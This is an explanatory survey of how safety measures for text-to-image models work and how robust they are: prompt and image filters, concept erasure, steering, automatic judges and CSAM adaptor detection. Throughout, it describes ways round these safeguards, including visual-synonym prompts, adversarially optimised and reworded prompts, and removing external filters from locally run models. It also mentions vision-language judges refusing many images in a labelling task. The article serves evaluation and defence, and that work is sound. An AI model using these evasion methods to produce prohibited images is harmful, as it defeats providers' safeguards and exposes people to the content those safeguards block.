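# How well text-to-image safety measures withstand explicit, visually disguised and adversarial prompts

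## How image generators are made safe, and what counts as an unfamiliar prompt

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Such models learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, which include pornography and violence. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of Stable Diffusion, a widely used model whose developers published its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Its training data held over 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, and the developers kept the images that the collection's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. The model can therefore draw nudity and gore, and it sometimes does so when the prompt mentions neither.

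Providers and researchers use safety measures that filter what goes into or comes out of the model, change the model so that it no longer draws a certain thing, or correct the picture while it forms. Designers tune each measure on particular words or examples, but users can write other kinds of prompts. A measure is robust to the extent that it still works on those prompts.

### From text to picture

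Diffusion models make a picture by starting from random values and removing noise. A neural network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in the current values, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. One subtraction is not enough to produce a clean picture, so the program repeats the step, often 50 times. Stable Diffusion and related models do this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a decoder expands the final latent into pixels.

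A second network, the text encoder, processes the prompt. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), marks the start and end, pads the sequence to a fixed length and converts each position into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this produces 77 embeddings of 768 numbers each (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *SafeGuider*). Prompts with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, which is why several safety measures work on embeddings rather than words.

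The denoiser takes in the embeddings through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced into latent diffusion models as a way to condition them on text. The calculation is:

softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

The queries, Q, come from the regions of the latent, while the keys, K, and values, V, come from the text embeddings; d is the length of each query. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for every pairing of a region with a token. The softmax function turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the weights as a soft alignment between text and image that determines which parts of the prompt influence which regions. A denoiser runs many of these calculations in parallel, each in its own attention head, and adds up the results.

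Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use a transformer as the denoiser and pass text and image through the same attention layers. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, point out that in both designs meaning enters through the text encoder.

Most of these systems also strengthen the influence of the text, with a technique from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). A single network makes two noise predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty input in its place. Training prepares the network for both tasks by leaving out the text at random. The program then combines the predictions:

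guided noise = ε(z) + η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the current latent and c is the embedded prompt. The term ε(z) is the unconditional prediction, made without the prompt, and ε(z, c) is the conditional prediction, made with it. The strength η is typically 7.5. If the network predicts 0.20 for one value in the latent without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Guidance has increased the prompt's effect from 0.04 to 0.30. The difference in the square brackets is the prompt's contribution at that step, which a safety measure can monitor or alter.

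### Where a safety measure can act

Suppose a provider does not allow gore, and a user asks for a street with blood on the ground. The request first reaches the prompt filter, a classifier that can refuse it before image generation starts. The simplest kind is a list of banned words. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (Brack, Schramowski and Kersting, 2023) worked with a list of 800 banned words from the image service Midjourney. Other filters use the prompt's embeddings: Latent Guard detects harmful concepts in them, and GuardT2I converts them back into ordinary language for inspection. Prompt filters take little compute, but they have no information about the picture.

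Safety training can also be applied to the text encoder. Farashah and colleagues pair each prompt that contains an unwanted concept with a similar prompt that lacks it, then retrain the encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish the two sets of embeddings. A word such as "blood" still reaches the encoder, but the denoiser receives an embedding close to that of the harmless prompt.

A provider can also change the denoiser. Some methods fine-tune it over many training steps, while others calculate the change directly, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*. These direct methods edit the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention so that the unwanted concept gives the output of a harmless substitute. A second condition is meant to preserve other concepts. Any such change to the weights of the denoiser or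 text encoder is called concept removal, also known as concept erasure or unlearning.

Steering acts while the image is being generated and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third noise prediction to the two in the guidance formula. It bases this prediction on a written list of unwanted content and moves the image away from that content. A more recent example, AEGIS head steering (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pushes the output of selected attention heads away from a prohibited concept. An unrelated concept-removal method from February 2026 has the same acronym.

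A safety check can also stop a request partway through generation. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the two branches that guidance already runs, one with the prompt and one without. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, they subtract the denoiser's internal signals without the prompt from those with it, then pass a summary of the differences to a simple linear classifier. If the score is too high, generation ends at step 15. They tested this on five generators and eight collections of unsafe prompts, with a threshold that wrongly stopped 5% of harmless prompts. On average, the classifier caught between 92% and 96% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. These figures count prompts rather than pictures, because Li and colleagues want to stop a risky prompt even when it would not have produced an unsafe picture.

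The image filter comes last and classifies the finished picture. The Safety Checker that comes with Stable Diffusion replaces any picture it classifies as unsafe with a black image. An image filter can catch prohibited content however the prompt is worded, but only after the provider has used the computing power to generate the picture. Services can combine several of these measures. For example, OpenAI describes a monitor for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that checks the text and images given to the generator, then checks the output before the user receives it.

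Researchers group these measures in different ways, which makes their papers harder to compare. Qi and colleagues divide defences into internal and external, and class Safe Latent Diffusion as internal, along with methods that rewrite weights. Li and colleagues sort defences by what they observe and when they intervene. Huang and colleagues sort them by what they target. They argue that most defences of every type share a weakness: their designers have to name the unsafe concept explicitly, as a word to filter, a concept to remove or a prompt for locating the parts of the model to suppress.

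### Three kinds of prompt

An explicit prompt asks for prohibited content in recognisable words, such as "blood". A visual synonym prompt uses harmless words that produce a picture resembling the prohibited content. For example, "spilled red paint" produces something that a viewer would take for blood. An adversarially optimised prompt comes from an automated search for text that gets past a safety measure. It often looks like gibberish, because the search uses the model's internal numbers and does not follow the rules of a language.

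Huang and colleagues define visual synonyms more exactly by comparing the red paint prompt with an explicit prompt about a bloody crime and a harmless control about spilled blue paint. In the text encoder, the embedding of the red paint prompt must be closer to that of the blue paint prompt than to that of the explicit one, by at least a set margin. In the generated pictures the reverse must hold, with the red paint picture moving away from the blue paint picture and towards the bloody one. Neither condition depends on what the user wants. An artist who needs red paint on a floor can type the same words as someone who wants gore, and a defence can only check the words and the picture.

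The kinds of prompt also differ measurably inside the model. Qi and colleagues compared the embeddings of ordinary captions, prompts that replace explicit terms with milder ones, and optimised prompts full of odd symbols. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two collections have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. The reworded prompts scored 0.496 against the captions. The optimised prompts scored 0.993 against the captions and 1.000 against the reworded prompts. Optimised prompts are therefore easy to spot with a detector that works on embeddings, even if they contain no banned word. Reworded prompts are closer to ordinary language, so they are harder to separate from it.

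### In-domain and out-of-domain

A prompt is in-domain for a safety measure if designers used prompts of that kind to tune the measure, and out-of-domain if they did not. The same prompt can therefore be in-domain for one measure and out-of-domain for another.

If a concept-removal method is tuned on the word "nudity", explicit prompts with that word are in-domain. Visual synonyms are out-of-domain because nothing in the tuning connected their harmless words with nude pictures. Huang and colleagues applied Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a concept-removal method, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on 89 visual synonym prompts for nudity. A nudity detector flagged about 80% of the resulting images. When they repeated ESD with visual synonyms in the tuning data, which made such prompts in-domain, the detector flagged none.

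For AEGIS head steering, the positions are reversed. Huang and colleagues chose the attention heads using 60 visual synonym prompts per concept, so visual synonyms are in-domain, and explicit and adversarially optimised prompts are out-of-domain. The separation is incomplete because, although explicit wording played no part in choosing the heads, the method takes its steering direction from a plainly worded sentence, which for violence is "A photo of a bloody violent scene".

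An optimised prompt can also be in-domain for one defence and out-of-domain for another. Qi and colleagues trained the SafeGuider prompt classifier partly on prompts from the MMA-Diffusion collection, so other prompts from that collection are in-domain for SafeGuider. The same collection is out-of-domain for AEGIS head steering, which Li and colleagues trained on 144 plain examples of each concept and 256 harmless ones. They used no attack prompts in training, so all the attack collections in their tests are out-of-domain. Readers need to know what was in a defence's tuning data to interpret a claim that it "generalises to out-of-domain attacks".

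### The prompt sets that recur in the tests

Most evaluations draw on the same few collections:

- I2P (short for "inappropriate image prompts") contains 4,703 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion, in seven categories that include sexual content, violence and self-harm.
- Ring-A-Bell extracts a prohibited concept from the embedding space and works it into prompts that look neutral on the surface.
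- MMA-Diffusion uses the model's gradients (signals that show how a change in the input would change the result) to find text whose embedding matches prohibited content. Its public set covers nudity only.
- P4D, or Prompting4Debugging, adds trainable tokens to a prompt and optimises them.
- SneakyPrompt replaces sensitive terms with alternatives that preserve the meaning.

Apart from I2P, these names refer both to an attack method and to prompts made with it, so two papers that report results "on Ring-A-Bell" may have used different prompts. Huang and colleagues, for instance, generated their own from 95 nudity prompts and 235 violence prompts in I2P.

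The labels vary as well:

| Prompt set | Label in Huang and colleagues | Status for AEGIS head steering | Label in Qi and colleagues | Status for SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Explicit | Out-of-domain | Vocabulary substitution | Out-of-domain |
| Ring-A-Bell | Adversarial | Out-of-domain | Symbol injection | Out-of-domain |
| MMA-Diffusion | Adversarial | Out-of-domain | Symbol injection | In-domain |
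| P4D | Adversarial | Not in the tests | Symbol injection | Out-of-domain |
| SneakyPrompt | Synonym substitution | Not in the tests | Vocabulary substitution | Out-of-domain |

The disagreement over how to classify I2P matters most, because so many papers rely on it. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues used it as their set of explicit prompts, although their background section lists it with attacks that swap prohibited words for synonyms. In October 2025, Qi and colleagues classed it as vocabulary substitution and described its prompts as carefully crafted.

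Given how I2P was built, neither label fully fits, and it is best understood as a mixture of some prompts that name inappropriate content and many that do not. Schramowski and colleagues took 26 keywords for inappropriate content and searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for up to 250 pictures per keyword. The search matched keywords to pictures, and the researchers collected the prompt behind each picture, whatever its wording. They found that an automatic toxicity score rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Brack and colleagues later found that the Midjourney list would have blocked 34%. They also note that the service where users wrote these prompts had no prompt filter, so many of the prompts name inappropriate content openly. *PromptGuard* (2025) reports that some I2P categories contain wrongly labelled prompts, and leaves out the sexual prompts because of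 their quality.

Huang and colleagues kept only I2P prompts with a recorded chance of at least 50% of producing inappropriate images. Brack and colleagues found that banned words are more common among such prompts, but they also counted roughly 1,100 that contain none. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any defence, Huang and colleagues' violence classifier flagged 13% of the images from their I2P violence prompts, compared with 65% from their visual synonyms. The I2P share would probably be higher if most of those prompts openly asked for bloodshed. The low share may also partly reflect the choice of classifier, because the 50% threshold rests on different classifiers and a broader definition of inappropriate content. Either way, a low rate of violations on I2P is weak evidence that a defence can handle explicit requests for violence.

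### What the attacker can reach

Tests also differ in how much access the attacker has. With the least access, the attacker can only type prompts into a service and see the output. Huang and colleagues point out that visual synonyms need no more than this. With the most access, the attacker has the model's weights and can use gradients to search for prompts. An attacker may also know which defence is in place and target it specifically, which is called an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues assume the strongest case, in which the attacker has the weights and full knowledge of the defence.

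Access to the weights also lets users remove some safety measures. Prompt filters, image filters and steering run as separate code around the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Concept removal is part of the downloaded weights, so it stays in place. Schramowski and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in 2022, when they tried Lexica's image generator with prompts whose pictures Stable Diffusion's own Safety Checker withholds. Lexica produced the pictures, apparently without any restriction.

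## How a violation is judged and counted

A single test of a safety measure can produce thousands of pictures, and people rarely check them all. Researchers usually have an automatic judge decide which pictures are violations, then calculate an attack success rate from its decisions. The rate depends on the judge, its settings and what the researchers count, so two papers can report very different rates for the same pictures.

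### The usual judges

NudeNet, which is often used to judge nudity, detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a label and a confidence score. Researchers decide which labels count and how high the score must be. Huang and colleagues count nine labels at a threshold of 0.5. Their list includes feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, so the 80% that NudeNet flagged in their test of ESD may include pictures that few people would call nude. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) counts only genitalia, breasts and buttocks. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false alarms at lower settings.

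Several other judges build on CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space. Q16 compares an image's embedding with a fixed set of learned embeddings, one of which represents safe content, and flags the image if its closest match is any of the others (*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). Q16 covers violence and hate as well as sexual content. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, which can also serve as a judge, flags any image whose embedding is close to at least one of 17 sensitive concepts, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025). The Multi-Headed Safety Classifier has a separate output for each type of unsafe content. It comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), which divides unsafe images into sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political ones. Huang and colleagues use it to judge violence.

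Vision-language models such as InternVL2, GPT-4o and Gemini receive an image and a written instruction and return a verdict or a score. Researchers can change the definition of a violation by rewriting the instruction, without training a new classifier.

These judges often disagree. In *From Seed to Harvest*, one set of attack prompts succeeded 12.5% of the time when judged by Q16 and 1.5% when judged by the Stable Diffusion filter. Some researchers combine judges. *SHIFT* (2026), for example, counts an I2P picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it, which catches more violations but adds the false alarms of both.

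Two judges can report different numbers of violations and still rank defences in the same order. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the violence scores given by GPT-4o and Q16 across many defences and settings, and found a correlation of 0.943. The correlation could be this high even if one judge consistently reported twice as many violations as the other. Only a comparison with human labels can show which judge is more accurate.

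### How often the judges are right

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), who work at the company White Circle, made that comparison in *RISE* with about 1,300 human-labelled pictures. The pictures come largely from commercial services, including OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Google's Nano Banana 2. For each judge, the researchers report precision, the share of flagged pictures that people also labelled as violations, and recall, the share of human-labelled violations that the judge flagged. The table gives precision first and recall second, for nudity.

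| Service | Violations in sample | NudeNet | Q16 | InternVL2 | Calibrated Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | .88 / .55 | .58 / .87 | .70 / .83 | .87 / .76 |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | .67 / .08 | .27 / .57 | .35 / .79 | .67 / .70 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | .71 / .24 | .80 / .19 | .33 / .95 | .68 / .71 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | .17 / .05 | .22 / .09 | .29 / .95 | .56 / .91 |
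| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | .60 / .12 | .16 / .81 | .19 / .88 | .51 / .73 |

NudeNet found more than half of the violations from Leonardo.ai, the most permissive of these services, but at most a quarter of those from the others. The stricter services probably block the most obvious nudity, which leaves the borderline pictures that NudeNet tends to miss. InternVL2 found most violations on every service, but about two thirds or more of its flags on the four stricter ones were wrong.

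Gemini 2.5 Flash did better partly because Kharlapenko and colleagues prepared it for the task. They wrote strict criteria for each category, revised them after trial runs and then left them unchanged. They also used human labels to help choose a score threshold of 0.7. On 582 labelled pictures of sexual content, raising the threshold to 0.8 increased precision from .70 to .95 but cut recall from .84 to .39. Among other vision-language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261 of the 582 pictures, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. Researchers who use such a model have to decide whether to count a refusal as a violation, as a safe picture or not at all.

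The human labels are uncertain too. Annotators chose among three labels (no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation), and only explicit violations counted. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was .46 to .57 for nudity, depending on the service, and .24 to .38 for violence, self-injury, suicide and hate on DALL·E 3. Whether an image counts as violent often depends on context, such as whether a viewer takes a red liquid for blood. Visual synonyms create this kind of doubt, so their scores need especially careful interpretation.

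The study may favour Gemini in two ways. The annotators were part of the research team, so they could have shared the ideas behind Gemini's criteria even though they received little written guidance. The team also selected pictures for the main nudity set by Gemini score, taking extra ones from the high end. Violations that Gemini had scored low were therefore less likely to be included, which probably makes its recall look better than it is.

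A vision-language model also ranked first in a larger comparison, *JailbreakDiffBench* by Jin, Weng and colleagues, which covers prompt filters, image filters and the attacks against them. For the image part, people labelled 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten generators.

| Judge | Unsafe pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multi-Headed Safety Classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% |
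| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure image moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Different definitions of "unsafe" explain part of the gap. The benchmark's unsafe categories include pictures of political figures and famous people, and the instruction for GPT-4o lists the same categories. A commercial moderation service follows its own policy, which may not prohibit a politician's portrait. The low figures for Azure and OpenAI therefore do not show that these services miss nudity or gore at the same rate. A narrower definition can also be easier to match. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), for example, reports 91.8% accuracy for a small model that works from human-written reasons why each prompt is risky.

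### What judge errors do to a success rate

Suppose an attack on a service like DALL·E 3 produces 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are true violations. With a recall of .08, NudeNet finds 8 of them. If its precision is .67, those 8 are two thirds of the pictures it flags, so it flags about 12 and the measured success rate is 1.2%. InternVL2 finds 79 violations, but at a precision of .35 it flags about 226 pictures, and the measured rate is 22.6%. With calibrated Gemini, the measured rate is about 10.4%, close to the true 10%, because it has about as many false alarms as missed violations.

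The example assumes that precision stays the same, but precision generally changes with the base rate, which is the share of pictures that are violations. The base rate was 28% (53 of 189) in the DALL·E 3 sample and is 10% in the example. When violations are rarer, there are more harmless pictures for a judge to flag by mistake. The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless pictures that the judge flags, is a better figure to carry over. The published precision and recall imply that NudeNet flagged 2 of the 136 pictures without an explicit violation, Gemini flagged 18 and InternVL2 flagged 79. Applying these rates to the example gives a different result.

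| Judge | Reported rate if precision stays the same | Reported rate if the false-positive rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| InternVL2 | 22.6% | about 60% |
| Calibrated Gemini | 10.4% | about 19% |

The values in the last column are probably too high for most real tests, because the labelled sample has an unusually large share of borderline pictures. They still show how much a reported rate can change when a judge rates a different mix of pictures.

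Base rates vary widely. *InGuard* (2026) ran the same risky prompts on five generators, and its judge flagged between 21.6% and 94% of the pictures, depending on the generator and the type of risk. An effective defence also lowers the base rate. If a judge flags 58% of harmless pictures, as InternVL2 did in the DALL·E 3 sample, even a perfect defence would have a measured attack success rate of 58%.

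Researchers can correct a reported rate if they have a human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the approach for language models that grade text, and the arithmetic also applies to pictures. A reported rate combines the violations that the judge catches with the harmless items it flags. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

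Correcting the reported rate means dividing by the judge's recall minus its false-positive rate. This difference is very small when the judge barely distinguishes violations from harmless pictures. For the DALL·E 3 sample, it is about 0.06 for NudeNet and 0.57 for Gemini, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of about 16 points after correction with NudeNet and less than 2 with Gemini.

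*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing these figures with confidence intervals and warns against using one calibration for several models without justification. The nudity results support that warning. NudeNet's recall was .55 on Leonardo.ai and .05 on Nano Banana 2, so a correction based on one service would be badly wrong for the other.

Kharlapenko and colleagues adjust most of their results outside nudity more simply, by multiplying the success rate based on Gemini's judgments by Gemini's measured precision. This removes the estimated false alarms but does not add back the violations that Gemini missed. Their final rates for nudity count only violations that people confirmed, and reach 13% on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, and 40% on the more permissive Leonardo.ai.

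### What goes into the count

Even with a perfect judge, researchers can count different events. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe prompts that get past a filter, whatever picture results. An attack success rate normally also requires the picture to be a violation. Jin and colleagues tested five attacks with 400 prompts on each of several generators. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier filtered the pictures, and GPT-4o was the judge. Their bypass rate counts prompts that pass both filters.

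DACA, an attack that uses a language model to reword requests, got 228 of 400 prompts past both filters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a bypass rate of 57%. Only 33 of the 400 prompts produced a picture that GPT-4o classified as harmful, a success rate of 8.25%, and human reviewers agreed on 32 of them (8%). Dividing the 33 by the prompts that passed the filters, instead of by all 400, would have given a success rate of 14.5%. Another rewording attack, PGJ, had a bypass rate of 51.75% and a success rate of 5.75% on the same generator. Rewording can get a prompt past a filter by removing the content that made the request unsafe, so a bypass rate alone does not measure harm.

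In this set-up, a picture counts as a success only if the image filter passes it and GPT-4o then flags it, so the success rate also depends on the two classifiers disagreeing. According to the formulas in the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), a human label matters only if GPT-4o has flagged the picture. Five annotators decided by majority vote and discussed cases without a majority. Their labels can remove GPT-4o's false alarms from the human-verified rate but can't add violations it missed.

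Another choice is whether to count pictures or prompts. When Kharlapenko and colleagues re-tested one earlier attack with their calibrated judge, 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) succeeded, but only 2.9% of the pictures were violations. A judge modelled on the attack's original set-up had counted 55 of the 75 prompts as successes. In its nudity test, *SHIFT* adds up NudeNet's detections, so one picture with several exposed body parts can add several units to the total.

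Prompt-level rates usually rise with the number of tries, because a prompt counts as successful if any one of its pictures is a violation. If each picture has the same chance p of being a violation and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a 5% chance per picture, this formula gives 14% over three tries and 19% over four. Kharlapenko and colleagues use three tries per prompt, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from a paper that generates one picture per prompt. The formula usually overstates the increase because some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. If one prompt in twenty succeeded every time and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 5% however many pictures the researchers made.

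Repeated tries also increase false positives. A judge that wrongly flags 13% of harmless pictures would wrongly count 34% of harmless prompts as successes after three tries, if its errors are independent. Best-of-three counting therefore needs a judge with a low false-positive rate, or people who check the flagged pictures.

The success rate also depends on which prompts are in the denominator. Jin and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 prompts in I2P. They classed 36.3% as safe or irrelevant to image safety and another 35.1% as copyright problems, a category the original collection lacked. They put only 122 prompts in the sexual category and 114 under physical harm or violence. A test on all of I2P therefore includes many prompts that do not ask for prohibited content, which keeps the success rate low even without a defence. This may also help explain why Huang and colleagues' classifier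 flagged so few pictures from their I2P violence prompts.

### Small test sets

Many of these rates are based on few examples. NudeNet's precision of .67 on DALL·E 3 comes from about six flagged pictures, four of them correct. The 95% Wilson interval, which shows the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from 30% to 90%. The recall estimate is more certain because it is based on 53 violations, and its interval runs from 3% to 18%. NudeNet clearly missed most nudity in this sample, but six flags are too few to show how reliable its positive decisions are.

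Success rates are also less certain when a test uses fewer prompts. If a test finds violations for 5% of its prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 7% with 1,000 prompts, 2% to 11% with 100, and 1% to 24% with 20. The true rate can be above zero even when a test finds no violations. When Huang and colleagues added visual synonyms to ESD's tuning data, NudeNet flagged none of the pictures from 89 prompts. If each prompt produced one picture, the true rate could still be as high as 4%.

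The right sample size for a confidence interval is the number of independent prompts, which is often much smaller than the number of pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues give the budget for each run as a number of calls to the image service. Each prompt takes three calls, so a budget of 1,500 calls covers at most 500 prompts. For this reason, they did not calculate confidence intervals from the number of calls. Their search also generates many prompts from the same few strategies, so even 500 prompts contain less information than 500 unrelated ones would.

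### Pictures that match a detector but not the request

Automatic detectors can overstate the danger even when they correctly find a prohibited feature. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three attacks to test more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that success rates based only on a detector substantially overestimate practical risk, because some pictures strayed from the prompt and others contained generation errors. They propose a stricter measure, Advanced ASR, which aims to count only unsafe pictures that fit the intended meaning and look plausible.

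With this measure, Han and colleagues found that many modified models remained safer than expected even without added safeguards. The high-risk models included some that their publishers openly offered for sexual content and others that looked harmless until the researchers tested them. The researchers reported the high-risk models to Hugging Face.

This finding is consistent with NudeNet's low recall on commercial services, because a detector can overcount violations in one setting and undercount them in another. Attacks on open models can produce many distorted pictures that falsely trigger the detector, while strict services let through subtle violations that it misses.

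Advanced ASR is useful for measuring whether an attacker can get the picture they want. It is less useful when the concern is a user receiving an unexpected nude picture, since a picture can be unwelcome without matching the prompt. Jin and colleagues also require the picture to match the original request in their definition of a successful attack, but they leave this condition out of their success rate formula and report the match separately.

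### Comparing with the unmodified model

A violation rate may also be low because the original model cannot draw the concept from the test's wording, whether or not the defence works. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) shows this problem with a benchmark that tests concept removal on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and the seven I2P categories of inappropriate content. Its prompts name the concept, use a synonym or describe it without naming it. For instance, a model from which "dog" has been removed can still draw one when the prompt describes a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Unlike visual synonyms, these descriptions still refer to the removed concept.

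Wei and colleagues generate 30 pictures per prompt and measure how often a classifier no longer finds the removed concept. Their 13 metrics also cover the effect on similar concepts, computing time, image quality, and gender and ethnic bias. For objects, a method called MACE scored 98.6% on removal when the prompt named the object, but 70.5% with long descriptions. MACE also damaged related concepts. The model drew random other objects correctly 91.6% of the time, but objects similar to the removed one only 79.4% of the time.

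NudeNet, Q16 and an object classifier checked the generated images for the concept, and the table shows how often they did not find it. The results for inappropriate content need to be compared with those of unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Model | Prompt names the concept | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 47.1% | 60.6% |
| With ESD | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| With UCE | 62.4% | 66.7% |
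| With MACE | 81.4% | 65.5% |

MACE improved on the unmodified model by 34 percentage points when the prompt named the concept, but by only 5 points with long descriptions. ESD's improvement fell from 33 points to 10. UCE, which like MACE edits the cross-attention weights, scored higher on descriptions, but its improvement over the unmodified model fell from 15 points to 6. The unmodified model already left the concept out of most pictures it made from long descriptions, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method removed the concept. These figures also count a removal as successful when the judges missed a concept that was in the picture.

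The effect is even stronger for celebrities. The unmodified model failed to produce the right person from a long description 92.5% of the time, so almost any removal method would score well.

### Testing a model without making pictures

Researchers cannot count violations in this way for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because generating it is illegal in the United States and many other countries, even for a safety test. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that inspects a model's internal signals instead.

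Gaussian probing tests LoRA adaptors, small files of weight changes that specialise an existing image model for a certain subject or style. Users can share these files easily, and a hosting site has to decide whether to accept them. The method loads an adaptor into its base model and feeds the model random noise without a prompt. As the model denoises the input, the program records signals from selected internal layers, without ever decoding them into a picture, and averages them over the denoising steps. It repeats this with fresh noise, up to 512 times in the CSAM tests, and averages again. A simple classifier then compares the result with those of adaptors whose training content is known.

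Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to 18 CSAM adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, without exposing them to the underlying images. The team compared these with about 1,000 adaptors for harmless or adult content from the sharing site CivitAI. The classifier identified every CSAM adaptor. Its error rate on harmless adaptors was highest for FLUX.1-dev, at 4.21%, and below 1% for the other two models. It also flagged some adult adaptors as CSAM, and the researchers could not rule out that the creators of these adaptors had used illegal images.

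WebWire's July 2026 announcement, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the result as 100 percent accuracy. That figure is recall, not accuracy, because the classifier also raised false alarms. The samples are small, so finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true recall as low as about 82%, and 74 out of 74 with one as low as about 95%. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups are separable in their data, not that detection would be near-perfect in use.

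The reliability of a flag also depends on the base rate. If one in every 1,000 uploaded adaptors were specialised for CSAM, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms for each real case. A hosting site could still use the method to choose which uploads to investigate, but it would need further evidence to confirm a flag.

Adult adaptors often have larger weight changes than harmless ones, and a classifier that reads the raw weights can rely on that difference. When the researchers applied a simple disguise, giving all adaptors weight changes of the same size, this classifier got worse but Gaussian probing did not. Gaussian probing tests whether someone trained an adaptor directly on illegal material, so it may not detect a harmful ability that appears only when a user combines several adaptors.

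In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute classify adaptors from their weights, without running the model. They extract the main direction of change from each layer of an adaptor and train a classifier on those directions. They used only legal stand-ins, such as adaptors trained on synthetic faces of children, young people and adults. The classifier separated the three age groups with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a wider set of 957 harmless adaptors, it recognised the subject about as well as Gaussian probing did. They did not test it on actual CSAM adaptors, so its recall for them is unknown.

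## Filters that check the prompt or the finished image

A filter may check single words, the whole prompt, the text encoder's embedding of it or the finished image. What it checks largely determines which unsafe prompts it misses, and its threshold determines how many harmless requests it refuses.

### Keyword lists

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested a list of banned words on their own collection of prompts. They used a language model to write unsafe prompts about 723 harmful concepts, such as "murder", and a harmless counterpart to each. For example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". They also made two other versions of the unsafe prompts, one that replaces the concept with a synonym and one that replaces it with optimised text that has nearly the same embedding. Half of the prompts in each test are harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the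 time.

On explicit prompts, a keyword filter was right 80.5% of the time for one set of concepts and 89.5% for another. Its accuracy fell to 54.9% and 48.2% when the prompts used synonyms, and to 58.7% and 49.4% when they used optimised text. A filter that passed every prompt would score 50%, so the scores below 50% mean that this one also flagged some harmless prompts. It matched strings of letters, which can occur inside harmless words.

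### Classifiers that use the whole text

A text classifier estimates how likely the whole prompt is to be unsafe and refuses it if the score exceeds a threshold. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon offer such classifiers as moderation services, and developers can download free ones such as NSFW Text Classifier ("not safe for work"). These classifiers can recognise unsafe wording that is not on any blocklist. However, most are meant for text in general, and a politely worded prompt can still produce a prohibited picture.

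*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these services on large collections of prompts. OpenAI's service caught 82% of 500 prompts from the message board 4chan, which are mostly abusive statements, but only 2% of the milder I2P prompts and 6% of the more harmful ones. Microsoft's Azure service caught 99% of the 4chan prompts, but 12% of the milder I2P prompts and 22% of the more harmful ones.

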